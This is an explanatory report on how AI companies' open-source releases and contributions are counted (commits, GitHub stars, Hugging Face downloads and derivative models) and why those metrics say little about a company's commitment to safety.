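# AI companies' open-source contributions: how they are measured and what they show about commitment to safety

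## What do AI companies release, and what would show a commitment to safety?

AI companies sell access to their models, and most also publish some things for free, including program code, complete models, datasets, test results and tools for catching harmful output. The practice comes from open-source software, which is program code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (Young, 2026) traces it to the free software movement of the 1980s and 1990s, whose founders held that people have a right to run, modify and pass on the programs they use. This idea suits ordinary software better than AI models, because a programmer who has a program's source code has nearly everything needed to do those things. An AI model's behaviour comes from training, which requires code, data and a great deal of computing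 power, and a company can publish one part of this process while keeping the rest secret.

The things AI companies publish are easy to count, and a high count makes a company look good. Whether the count is also evidence that the company takes the dangers of its products seriously depends on what it published and what "seriously" means.

### What there is to publish

Much of what AI companies release contains no model. PyTorch, for example, is a software library for building neural networks. Meta led its development before donating it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) describes AI research as hardly imaginable without general software of this kind.

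Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the code that runs the model, they determine what it does. Muse Spark Open, a model Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model on their own machines without Meta knowing.

A company can also publish its training code (the programs that filtered the data and adjusted the weights), the training data itself, and documentation, such as the "model card" that describes a model's abilities and intended uses. It can also release safety tools, which other developers can use to test or protect their own systems. The menu on Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page lists a line of tools named Llama Protections under a separate heading for safety.

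The order in which a company trains a model affects what others can do with it later. The model first learns general patterns from an enormous body of text in pre-training, which is the expensive part. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. As Linåker and colleagues describe, once the weights are public, other people fine-tune the model (train it further to change its behaviour, at a small fraction of the original cost) or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. They often publish the result as a derivative model.

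Companies build many safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm, into the model during post-training. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also screen requests, filter answers and ban users. Once a company publishes the weights, others can run the model without those outside safeguards and try to remove the built-in ones by fine-tuning. Meta's model card for Muse Spark Open, quoted in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), mentions extra safety training to help the model withstand misuse on its own. The card also recommends that users add guardrails suited to their purpose, though Meta can do little more than recommend them.

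What people may legally do with a release depends on its licence. Standard licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT allow almost anything, but some companies write their own, as Meta did for Muse Spark Open. According to Lambert, Meta's licence requires products to display the words "Built with Muse", companies that earn more than $20 million a month to get a separate agreement, and users to follow an acceptable use policy. These terms also apply to the model's outputs and derivatives. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence. Many other models have no licence at all. Gabriel Toscano of Duke University examined about 20,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and found that nearly 60% of those labelled "open" had no licence, according to the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025). Users therefore could not easily tell what they were allowed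 to do with them.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source

A company with a closed model keeps the weights to itself. Customers send requests to its servers, usually through an API (a connection that lets one program call another), and get answers back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, even if everything else about it is secret. For a model to count as open source, the company must release the weights, the code and enough information about the training data for others to study and rebuild the model.

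Real releases fall at many points between these. For example, the chipmaker Nvidia publishes much of the data behind its Nemotron models, but not all of it (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard). People also use the term "open-source" loosely. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models named gpt-oss. The model-sharing site Hugging Face announced them in a post titled *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025), while Lambert lists them as open-weight.

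The difference between open weights and open source matters most to people who want to check a model. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that open weights let people find out whether they can run a model, but only open source lets them find out whether they can trust it. With only the weights, researchers can observe how a finished model behaves but have to guess why. They cannot, for instance, audit how the training data shaped the model's assumptions about different cultures.

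In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of a definition for AI. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. These freedoms are worth little to someone who lacks the materials, so the developer must also supply:

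- *Data information*: enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. This includes where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, plus lists of all data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, even for a fee.
- *Code*: the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed the data, under licences the Initiative approves.
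- *Parameters*: the weights and other settings, on terms the Initiative approves.

Developers do not have to share all their training data, though press accounts sometimes miss this. Young, for example, describes the data itself as a key element of the definition. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts data into four classes. Developers must share data that they can legally reshare. For public data that others can inspect, and for data that others can obtain or buy, they must say where it is. For data they cannot share, such as medical records, they need only provide a detailed description, which would let a hospital assemble a similar set from its own patients.

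Critics objected first to this last allowance. Writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends software users' rights, Kühn (2024) argued in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* that the public cannot reproduce a system whose training data is missing. He said the Initiative had decided early on that a definition no existing system could meet was pointless, and that this favoured companies that stood to gain from the label. He wanted the text reissued as recommendations. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that a neural network's training data *is* its source code, so a definition that permits secret data makes no sense.

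The Open Source Initiative replies that the comparison with source code is wrong. Humans write the Linux kernel line by line, but a model acquires its abilities in training, and people who want to change a trained model do not necessarily start from its original data. The Initiative adds that requiring the release of all the data would limit open-source AI to the few fields where all of it can legally be shared.

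This seems right about modifying a model but weaker about studying one. The Initiative itself grants that training data is important for study, which is one of its four freedoms. Kühn admitted that he did not know whether fully public training data was the only acceptable answer. A developer of Debian, a free operating system run by volunteers, proposed in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) that models without their original training data or program should not count as free software, then withdrew the proposal. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) still describes the disagreement as unresolved.

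Even the lenient version is hard to meet. The volunteers who tested the definition passed five models, and only one of them, Google's old T5, came from a big technology company. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Grok and Mixtral failed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it covers supplied the information about data that the definition requires.

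The Open Source Initiative's definition does not address safety. The organization calls responsible development "a separate conversation" and says only that the definition puts no barrier in its way. Whether a model meets the definition therefore doesn't show whether anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities.

### Who publishes what in late 2026

The table lists recent open-weight models from nine companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Moonshot are Chinese, Mistral is French and the rest are American. Companies don't always publish their newest or strongest models. Google, for example, keeps its Gemini models closed but publishes the smaller Gemma models, which are built from the same technology according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced a version for laptops. For the Chinese companies, *US Leadership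 on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists the leading models as of September, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares scores as of 3 December. The source for one small Mistral model is AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* news digest.

| Company | Open-weight models | Notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No Claude model | Claude is available only through an API | Lambert |
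| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | Apache 2.0 licence; no open-weight model on the company's list of releases from July to early November 2026 | Linåker and colleagues; OpenAI |
| Google | Gemma 4, including a 12B version (June 2026) | Gemini is closed | Lacombe and Martins; Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open (October 2026), Muse Glimmer | Restrictive licence on Muse Spark Open; the stronger Muse Wonder is closed | Lambert |
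| Alibaba | Qwen3.8, including Qwen3.8-Max | An earlier Qwen licence limited use in products with over 100 million active users | Stanford HAI; Open Source Initiative |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | The company did not disclose the training data of its earlier R1 | Hedlin; Smith and colleagues |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Performs better than Muse Spark Open | Lambert |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 (July 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on 3 December, at a level the best closed model had reached 93 days earlier | Raschka |
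| Mistral | Clipstral, a small model for searching images, video and text | Apache 2.0 licence; the company had announced the much larger Mistral Large 4 but not published its weights by 17 October | AIAIAI.FYI; Lambert |

Rows like these go out of date quickly. Meta was known for openness because of its Llama models, but in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported that this was the company's first model without open weights. Six months later Meta published Muse Spark Open, which was then the strongest American open-weight model. By Raschka's figures, Ergo took that place when Amazon published its weights on 1 December.

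A company's row also doesn't settle where it stands on policy. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed an open letter defending open-weight AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the signatories (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*), although two of the three had published weights themselves.

### Commitment, and what can stand in for it

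Commitment to safety here means a company's readiness to accept setbacks, such as delay or lost revenue, to prevent serious harm from its models. Serious harm includes helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Almost any company will choose the safer option when it loses nothing by doing so, so the informative cases are those where safety and profit conflict, such as when a company removes an ability that customers would have paid for or holds back a finished model while a rival launches.

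Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is probably Meta's earlier Muse Spark 1.2 with additional safety training, and that this training lowered its score on a widely used index of model performance by about one point. If so, Meta accepted a slightly worse product to make it harder to misuse. That kind of tradeoff is evidence of a commitment to safety, though a loss of one point is only weak evidence.

Outsiders rarely see such choices and cannot observe readiness directly, so they rely on a proxy, which is something they can measure in its place. A proxy's usefulness depends on how closely it tracks what it stands for. Exam results, for example, are a proxy for good teaching. Better teaching raises them, but so do private tutors and wealthier parents, and a school inspector who forgets this may praise the wrong schools.

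The number of models a company publishes is an ambiguous measure of its commitment to safety, because companies can have different reasons for publishing or withholding them. Anthropic would score zero for Claude, but it might withhold the weights because it worries about what others would do with them or because it prefers to sell access. A company that publishes many models might do so out of public spirit, to win developers away from a competitor, or because it hasn't considered the dangers.

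One difficulty is that a single release can simultaneously give something to others, disclose information about the company, and create risks of its own.

A release is a gift in the sense that it saves other people work and money. Training a large model is very expensive, and even the Debian proposal to exclude many such models from free software described publishing them under permissive licences as "a generous act". A release can be judged as a gift by how many people use it, what they build with it, and what conditions are attached.

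A disclosure is valuable for what outsiders learn from it, and the size of its audience hardly matters. A frank report on a model's failures in testing may have only two hundred readers, but they can learn a good deal from it about how the company works. The weights of a hugely popular model reveal little about which tests the company ran, what it found, or whether anyone inside argued for waiting. Smith and colleagues give a related warning that openness alone does not guarantee accountability.

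Publishing weights is also irreversible, because the developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Hedlin points out that users can often remove the safeguards, but still favours open weights. Whether open weights make the public safer or less safe on balance is disputed. Either way, a company that publishes a capable model has made a decision about risk on other people's behalf, and how carefully it made that decision is direct evidence of how committed it is to safety.

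A metric can accurately measure a company's open-source contributions without showing how committed the company is to safety. In August 2026, *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reported one billion downloads of Google's Gemma models. That is good evidence that developers find Gemma useful, but Google could have reached the same number after a year of safety testing or after none.

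## How are contributions to open-source software counted?

Rankings of companies' open-source work usually start from changes to program code. A project's repository holds its files and the history of every change to them. That history is made up of commits. Each commit is a saved set of changes, with a date and its author's name and email address. A commit counts as one whether it corrects a typo or adds ten thousand lines.

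### From commits to a ranking of companies

The Open Source Contributor Index (OSCI) is a typical ranking. The software company EPAM launched it in 2019, and it covers nearly 320 companies, according to EPAM's *Open Source Contributor Index in 2026* (2026). OSCI uses data from GH Archive, a public log of activity on GitHub, the main website for hosting repositories. Its software takes the pushes (uploads of commits) from this log and matches each author's email domain to a list of company domains, so a commit from an fb.com address is credited to Facebook. For each company, it counts "active contributors", who made at least ten commits in the period, and the "total community", who made at least one. EPAM leaves out universities, nonprofits and government bodies.

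EPAM has a stake in the result because it ranks itself in the top 20 and sells an analytics product developed from the index. But the code and the list of domains are public, so outsiders can check them.

Changes to GitHub's event feed have made the data for company rankings harder to obtain. GitHub (2025) announced that from 7 October 2025 it would drop commit details from push events to make the feed faster, and that users could look them up through a separate interface. *Breaking OSCI*, a post by the user ihrigb on the index's issue tracker, reported that commit authors' emails had disappeared and that the index no longer worked. EPAM's account from January 2026 describes the old method and doesn't mention the change. OSSInsight, a free analytics site, paused its rankings by stars, pull requests and issues after another change to the feed made it miss many of these events from mid-2025.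 Company rankings for 2026 should therefore state where their commit data came from.

Programmers' employers are also hard to identify. Many employees commit from private email addresses, which an index like OSCI can't connect to a company. *How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different?* (2024), a study of the programming language Rust, began with a similar rule, treating everyone with an address such as gmail.com as a volunteer. The researchers then corrected mistakes by searching the web for developers' names, and reached an accuracy of 94.3%. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) also drew on the "Company" field in GitHub profiles, but still describes data on employers as rarely usable without a lot of manual cleanup, which isn't feasible for hundreds of companies. The errors also skew rankings, because a company that makes its staff use work addresses will rank above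 an equally active one that doesn't.

Another difficulty is that one person may have several identities. For OpenStack, a cloud-computing project built by many companies, the analytics firm Bitergia had identified 8,840 distinct authors. The algorithm in *ALFAA* (2019) found only 6,271 in the same commits. Duplicates usually inflate a count of people, but they can also reduce it. If someone's twelve commits are split evenly between two addresses, neither identity reaches OSCI's threshold of ten. Researchers can avoid such errors by leaving out doubtful cases, but then some commits are not attributed to anyone. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) linked 74.7% of commits from 2023 to 2025 to an account and left the rest unassigned.

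Rules for sharing credit also differ. In the Linux Foundation's *Organization Contribution Index*, a contributor with two affiliations counts towards both organisations. The National Science Board's *Global Contributions and Collaborations in Open-Source Software* (2026), part of a US government series on science, divides each new repository equally among its developers, so someone who changed one line gets as much credit as someone who wrote the rest.

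The Board's list of top companies differs strangely from OSCI's. EPAM describes Google and Microsoft as the giants of its OSCI ranking, but GitHub itself and the security firm Snyk lead the Board's list for 2009 to 2024, and the top ten also includes NetEase, Yandex and VK. The last three run large free email services, so if the Board's analysts matched people to companies by email domain, they may have counted ordinary users as staff.

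### Bots and AI-written code

Careful analysts remove bots, such as programs that update a project's components automatically, before ranking contributors. This used to be fairly easy. *CHAOSS metrics in 2026* (2026), a critique of the standard open-source metrics, points out that the usual filters catch accounts with a bot label or a bot-like schedule but miss an AI coding agent that works through a person's account at plausible hours.

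The number of commits has risen sharply. GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, put the total for 2025 at 1 billion and the rate in April 2026 at 275 million a week (quoted in Daring Fireball, *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year*, 2026). Nobody knows what share of these commits AI wrote. Generated code is virtually impossible to tell from handwritten code (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, 2025), so researchers count only the cases that developers admit to.

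These disclosures give a minimum that varies a lot with the choice of projects. RedMonk's *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* found explicit AI markers in under 1% of commits to fifteen important projects in the first half of 2026. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found that the share of commits with a marker rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026 across 5,682 repositories behind widely used software. Most of the gap comes from the choice of projects. With RedMonk's detection rules, the rate for the first half of 2026 was 0.54% in its fifteen projects and 3.57% in the larger set.

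AI markers also make it less clear what a company's contribution is. More than half of the tool names that developers declared in the larger set were Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That is evidence of how many programmers use the product, and crediting Anthropic with their work would be a mistake. Microsoft's repositories supplied nearly all the marked commits in one package registry, NuGet, and autonomous agents made most of those. Microsoft paid for the work, but a count of contributors is meant to count people.

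Commit counts were easy to inflate even before AI. A programmer who saves every small step makes more commits than a colleague who saves once a day, and some projects squash several commits into one before accepting them. OSCI partly avoids this by counting people, but someone with ten trivial commits counts as much as someone with a thousand substantial ones.

### Whose projects benefit

Suppose company A makes 9,000 commits in a year and company B makes 1,200. A makes 5% of its commits to projects it doesn't own, and B makes 80%.

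| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| All commits | 9,000 | 1,200 |
| Commits to its own projects | 8,550 | 240 |
| Commits to other people's projects | 450 | 960 |

A has more commits in total, but B has more than twice as many commits to other people's projects. OSCI would not show this difference, because it covers all public repositories regardless of who owns them.

The better column to use depends on the question. Work on a company's own project can be very useful to others, as PyTorch was while Meta still ran it. But the company sets the project's direction and may need the code for its own products anyway. When it contributes to someone else's project, it has to persuade people outside the company to accept the change, so the work is more likely to be useful to them too.

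Neither column records whether the contributions relate to safety. A's 8,550 commits might include a tool that tests models for dangerous abilities, or they might all be routine changes to a website.

### Measures of a project's health

The CHAOSS project publishes standard definitions of open-source metrics, which describe software projects rather than companies. Its *Organizational Diversity* lists ways to measure how many organisations take part in a project and how much each of them does. These include each organisation's share of commits, lines of code, reviews and reported issues, as well as who employs the owners of important code and who sits on governing bodies.

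The best summary of dependence on companies is the elephant factor, the smallest number of companies whose employees together made at least half of the commits. CHAOSS's *Elephant Factor* gives an example with eight companies, which made 1,000, 433, 343, 332, 202, 90, 42 and 33 commits. Half of the total is 1,237.5. The largest company falls short of that alone, but the top two reach 1,433, so the elephant factor is 2. A low number means that the project would be in trouble if one or two companies left. (The text on CHAOSS's page has "high" and "low" the wrong way round. Bitergia's *Metric of the month the elephant factor* has them right.)

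A company that does most of the work on a project lowers the project's elephant factor. The metric doesn't show whether the company is dominating the project or being generous.

Commit counts also capture little of the work of maintainers, who review proposed changes and decide which to accept. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, therefore publishes reviews and approvals alongside commits for the people who have the right to change its code. Rankings can depend on the measure even within one project. In the OpenSSL (2026) tables, Eugene Syromiatnikov has the most commits, but someone else has the most changes. Counts of maintainers and board seats are also ambiguous, because these roles involve a lot of work but also give a company influence over what everyone else uses.

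Of all these measures, reviews are the most closely related to safety. A careful reviewer of an encryption library may stop a flaw that would have let criminals read people's messages. Some CHAOSS metrics also relate to this kind of security. One is "libyears", which adds up how far a project's components lag behind their latest versions. *CHAOSS metrics in 2026* considers libyears a poor guide to security, since an old version without known flaws may be safer than one published an hour ago. None of the metrics covers the risk that a project, even one secure against intruders, is part of a model that helps someone make a weapon.

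### Stars and downloads

GitHub users can "star" a repository to bookmark it or show approval. Stars are easy to collect, and many people use them as a measure of a repository's importance. OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology, reported in July 2026 that the number of AI repositories with at least 1,000 stars had grown from 2,159 to 4,806 in three years.

GitHub stars can also be bought, usually in batches of 50 or 100. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) built a detector for two suspicious patterns: an account that stars a single repository and then does almost nothing else, and a group of at least 50 accounts that star the same set of repositories, each within a 30-day window. Because sellers' accounts also star projects that haven't bought stars, in order to look normal, the researchers kept only repositories where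 suspicious stars made up more than half of the stars received in at least one month and more than a tenth of all stars received.

One study found 6.0 million suspected fake stars on GitHub from July 2019 to December 2024, and 18,617 repositories that had probably run a fake-star campaign. Fake stars never made up more than about 1% of all stars in a month, but they were concentrated in repositories trying to look popular. In July 2024, the peak month, one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month had a fake-star campaign.

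About 90% of the suspect repositories had already disappeared from GitHub, and their names suggest that most were malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Among those that survived, AI was the most common subject after spam and phishing, and many of these AI repositories accompanied academic papers or startup products. Fake stars helped promote a repository for less than two months, then became a liability.

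The detector has no access to private evidence such as IP addresses, so some of what it flags may be legitimate, but it found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. He and colleagues avoid naming repositories that aren't obviously malicious, so their results are not evidence against any particular AI company, though they are a good reason to distrust a small project's sudden popularity. Even genuine stars correlate only moderately with use, and a user can star a model's repository without looking at its safety tests.

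Downloads are closer to actual use. Scarf, a company that sells data on open-source downloads, launched a ranking of AI providers in 2026. Scarf's *Ollama Ahead of Azure?* explains that the ranking counts the distinct organisations that download software packages connected with each provider. An organisation counts once per provider per day, however many packages it downloads, so one large organisation can't dominate the result. Scarf doesn't observe how much anyone uses the models.

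Scarf's *Open Source AI Popularity Leaderboard* (2026) ranked OpenAI, Google Gemini and Anthropic highest among companies that develop their own models in its snapshot of 8 August 2026. Meta came 18th and Moonshot's Kimi 20th out of 21, although both have published strong open-weight models. The order makes sense because many of the packages Scarf counts are free software for connecting to a provider's models, including closed ones, so Anthropic can rank third without publishing Claude's weights. The leaderboard measures how widely a company's products have spread and, like Gemma's download total, is no guide to safety testing.

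Totals also favour companies that grew large years ago. Supabase's *Introducing the OSSCAR Index* (2026) ranks by growth instead. This helps readers find newcomers, but fast growth isn't a sign of caution either.

### Upkeep, and the case of llama.cpp

Much of the work of maintaining a project barely shows up in these counts. Maintainers read bug reports, work out which are real, and turn down bad proposals. AI has made this harder, since a plausible report or pull request (a proposed set of changes) now takes seconds to produce but as long as ever to check. *CHAOSS metrics in 2026* describes how this can reverse the meaning of a metric. A falling share of accepted pull requests used to make a project look unwelcoming, but now it may mean that maintainers are screening contributions properly. And if a maintainer quits but leaves a program running that accepts changes automatically, the statistics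 can still show an active maintainer.

Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA model on ordinary computers. The program now runs many open-weight models and underlies popular applications such as Ollama and LM Studio. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) analysed the 7,681 pull requests that the project had accepted by March 2026. To identify each contributor's employer, they checked whether the contributor belonged to the project's core organisation, then the email domain, then the company named in the contributor's profile. They resolved conflicts by hand and labelled the contributor "unknown" if none of these sources was reliable.

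Companies that own models have done very little to make them run in llama.cpp. Across the 69 model families with at least five accepted pull requests, the median owner had contributed none, and all owners together did 6.7% of the work. The core team did 34.4%, and people of unknown affiliation did 30.2%. Only seven companies had contributed anything to model support, and Meta was not one of them. Some of the unknown contributors may be owners' employees using private accounts, but the owners would overtake the core team only if more than nine in ten of them were.

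Chipmakers have been more active, with the aim of supporting their own hardware. The code that runs models on Nvidia chips has had about 800 accepted pull requests, more than the code for any other hardware, but Nvidia's engineers wrote only a minority of them. The largest individual contributor is a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology who works on it in a personal capacity. Nvidia has put more effort into Vulkan, a part of the program meant to work on any company's chips, and accounted for about half of the activity there by 2026. Some of its additions work only on Nvidia hardware, but Nvidia would still get full credit for them in a count of commits to other people's projects, like the one that put company B ahead.

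Volunteers and other individuals made about 65% of the accepted pull requests in the early quarters and about 30% by 2026. In February 2026 Hugging Face hired Gerganov and the core team, and the program kept its open-source licence. Several core developers now list Hugging Face as their employer on their profiles, so a ranking based on profiles would show a jump in the company's contributions even if the same people kept doing the same work. Lee and colleagues avoided this by keeping the core team as a separate group.

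They also sorted the pull requests by the part of the program each one changes: hardware support, model support, file conversion, applications and core code. None of these categories is about safety. The work makes open-weight models easier to run on private machines, outside the developer's control. Whether more of this work is good for public safety therefore depends on whether publishing the weights was good for it.

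## How are released models and their use counted?

People who run an open-weight model on their own machines usually download it from the Hub, Hugging Face's website. Anyone can open an account there, create a repository and upload a model or dataset to it. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August review of its own platform, reported 2.96 million public model repositories. Most statistics on the popularity of open-weight models come from the Hub's records.

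### Downloads, likes and derivatives

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) defines a download as any web request to the part of the site that hosts a model's files. Programs can make these requests as easily as people can, and AI coding agents now make them too. Many requests have little to do with use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) mentions that vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically fetches a small model called OPT-125M as part of its testing, though hardly anyone uses that model any more.

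Users can click to like a model on its page, much as they can star a repository on GitHub. The AI Wire reports that only one model was among both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded. Users like new, powerful models in the weeks after release, but keep downloading small, older ones for years.

Derivative models are harder to count. Someone who uploads a fine-tuned or compressed model can name its parent in a field called "base_model", and analysts count these entries. The total depends on what they include. In its spring review, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family, or over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Lambert and Brand are stricter, requiring more than five downloads and leaving out copies merely converted to another file format for use on a home computer. Even so, spam got past their filter in June 2024 and distorted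 that month's figures.

The choice of counting rule matters most for downloads. Suppose a software team's automated tests fetch a small model 1,000 times a day. Meanwhile a hosting firm fetches a huge model once, keeps the files on its own servers and uses them to answer questions from a million people. After 30 days, the counts look like this:

| Counting rule | Small model in the tests | Huge model at the hosting firm |
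|---|---|---|
| Every request | 30,000 | 1 |
| One per user per day | 30 | 1 |
| One per user per day, only for models less than a year old | 0 if the model is older | 1 |
| People who get answers from the model | Perhaps none | 1,000,000 |

Lambert and Brand count nearly every request, apart from some filtering of older data. Longpre and colleagues use the second rule throughout and the third for many of their results. They set the age limit because a better or cheaper model usually appears within a year, so later downloads tend to come from software that nobody has updated. These rules remove most of the small model's false lead, but no rule can add the million people to the count, because the hosting firm never has to contact Hugging Face again.

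### A few models get most of the downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* covers the longest period of any of these studies, from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, and the team used the company's internal logs to build a weekly history of downloads. The public pages show a model's downloads only for the past 30 days. After the team dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads, 851,000 of the 1.88 million models on the Hub remained. Those models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads, or 2.2 billion.

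The researchers then paid trained annotators to record details about the 200 most downloaded models of each week. Since many models stayed near the top for months, the 265 weekly lists contained only 2,875 different models, which had 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's spring review gives the same 49.6% as the share of "the top 200 most downloaded models", or 0.01% of the total, which is probably a misreading of the sample. The distribution is still very uneven, with about 0.15% of models getting half of all downloads.

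Longpre and colleagues tracked concentration over time with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, an economic measure that sums the squares of all market shares and equals 1 for a monopoly. Squaring makes the index sensitive to the largest share. Four developers with a quarter of the downloads each give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, while one developer with 70% and three with 10% each give 0.52.

By this measure, concentration was highest before late 2022, when Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Then Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion appeared, and thousands of hobbyists began publishing their own versions of it. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 grew from 20% to more than 50%. Concentration started to rise again in 2025 because of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

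The first version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes this as a shift in "economic power". A later version refers instead to "download-based concentration", which is more accurate because a download brings the developer no money.

The August review found even greater inequality, with 1.5% of repositories receiving 99.2% of downloads and 85.6% of models having fewer than 200. That leaves about 426,000 of the 2.96 million models with at least 200 downloads, half the number that Longpre and colleagues found a year before. Lifetime totals don't go down, so unless a great many models have left the Hub, the two sources must use different counting methods, and the difference between their figures shouldn't be read as a trend.

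Small models, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters, account for 83% of all-time downloads among models whose size is known. Those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. The most popular model is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a program, such as a search engine, can compare their meanings. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* found that it had 9.1% of the downloads of the 3,000 leading models in a July 2026 snapshot.

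According to The AI Wire, users and programs downloaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2 1.55 billion times in the first seven months of 2026. That is about 70% of the downloads Longpre and colleagues counted for all models over five years. The Hub has grown since then, but much of the difference is probably because the newer figure includes every request, while Longpre and colleagues counted only one per user per day.

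### Which countries and companies lead

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 prominent language models published since ChatGPT, rather than the whole Hub. They leave out image generators and models like all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which can dominate download figures without advancing the technology much. Hugging Face gave them monthly figures for the leading developers from November 2023 to July 2025, and they have collected the totals daily themselves since then. Lambert founded the ATOM Project, which campaigns for more open models from American developers, so he has an interest in showing that the United States is behind. But the list of tracked models is public, and other sources show a gap in the same direction.

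Estimates of China's lead differ considerably. *China is winning the open source AI race*, from daily.dev, gives the dates of Hugging Face's own figures and the American share in them.

| Source | Downloads counted | China | United States | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Models created from August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | Unaffiliated users 33.8%, international or online groups 23.8%, other countries the rest |
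| Hugging Face; daily.dev | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | Not broken down |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 36% | Europe 8% |

Most of the gap between the first two rows seems to come from how each counts developers with no assigned country. Longpre and colleagues put unaffiliated users and online groups in separate categories, which account for more than half of downloads. Without those categories, China's share would be 40% and America's 37%, almost the same as Hugging Face's 41% and 36.5%. Hugging Face must have left out most of these developers too, because its figures leave only 22.5% for everyone outside China and America, yet it reports elsewhere in its spring review that these developers account for about half of all downloads.

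Lambert and Brand's result is more favourable to China partly because they exclude older models for search and classification, such as Google's BERT, which account for many of the most downloaded American models. Among language models, Chinese developers overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American developers.

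Company rankings also vary with the method. *The ATOM Report* counts 942.1 million downloads for Qwen and 476.0 million for Meta's Llama up to March 2026. Qwen's lead comes mainly from small models. In February 2026, six Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Among models above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek is first, with 47% of downloads.

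*Economies of Open Intelligence*, by contrast, ranks an account called lmstudio-community first for models less than a year old, with 16.4%. DeepSeek has 9.6% and Qwen 4.6%, and Google, Meta and OpenAI are not in the top ten. The lmstudio-community account mostly repackages other developers' models so that they run on ordinary computers. Whether it or the original developer should get credit depends on the question being asked. The repackager made the model usable for many people, but the developer decided how to train it and whether to release it. Longpre and colleagues therefore also calculated some results giving all the credit to the original developer.

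### Three billion downloads, or two

In August 2026, Alibaba announced that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face had published *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026) the day before. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* compared the two and found that Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads that year, which makes Alibaba's figure nearly 50% higher.

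The most likely explanation is that Alibaba included activity on other websites. Hugging Face counts only activity on its own Hub, and Alibaba runs a rival platform, ModelScope. But Alibaba gave its total in an emailed statement, and outsiders can't check it against public logs as they can with the Hub's figures. Alibaba also claims more than 300,000 derivatives, while Hugging Face counts 151,448.

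Qwen ranks first in both downloads and derivative models. Fortune reports 418 million Hugging Face downloads in 2026 for Google and 227 million for Meta. Google is closer to Qwen in derivatives, with 82,506, according to Constellation Research, which quotes the August review.

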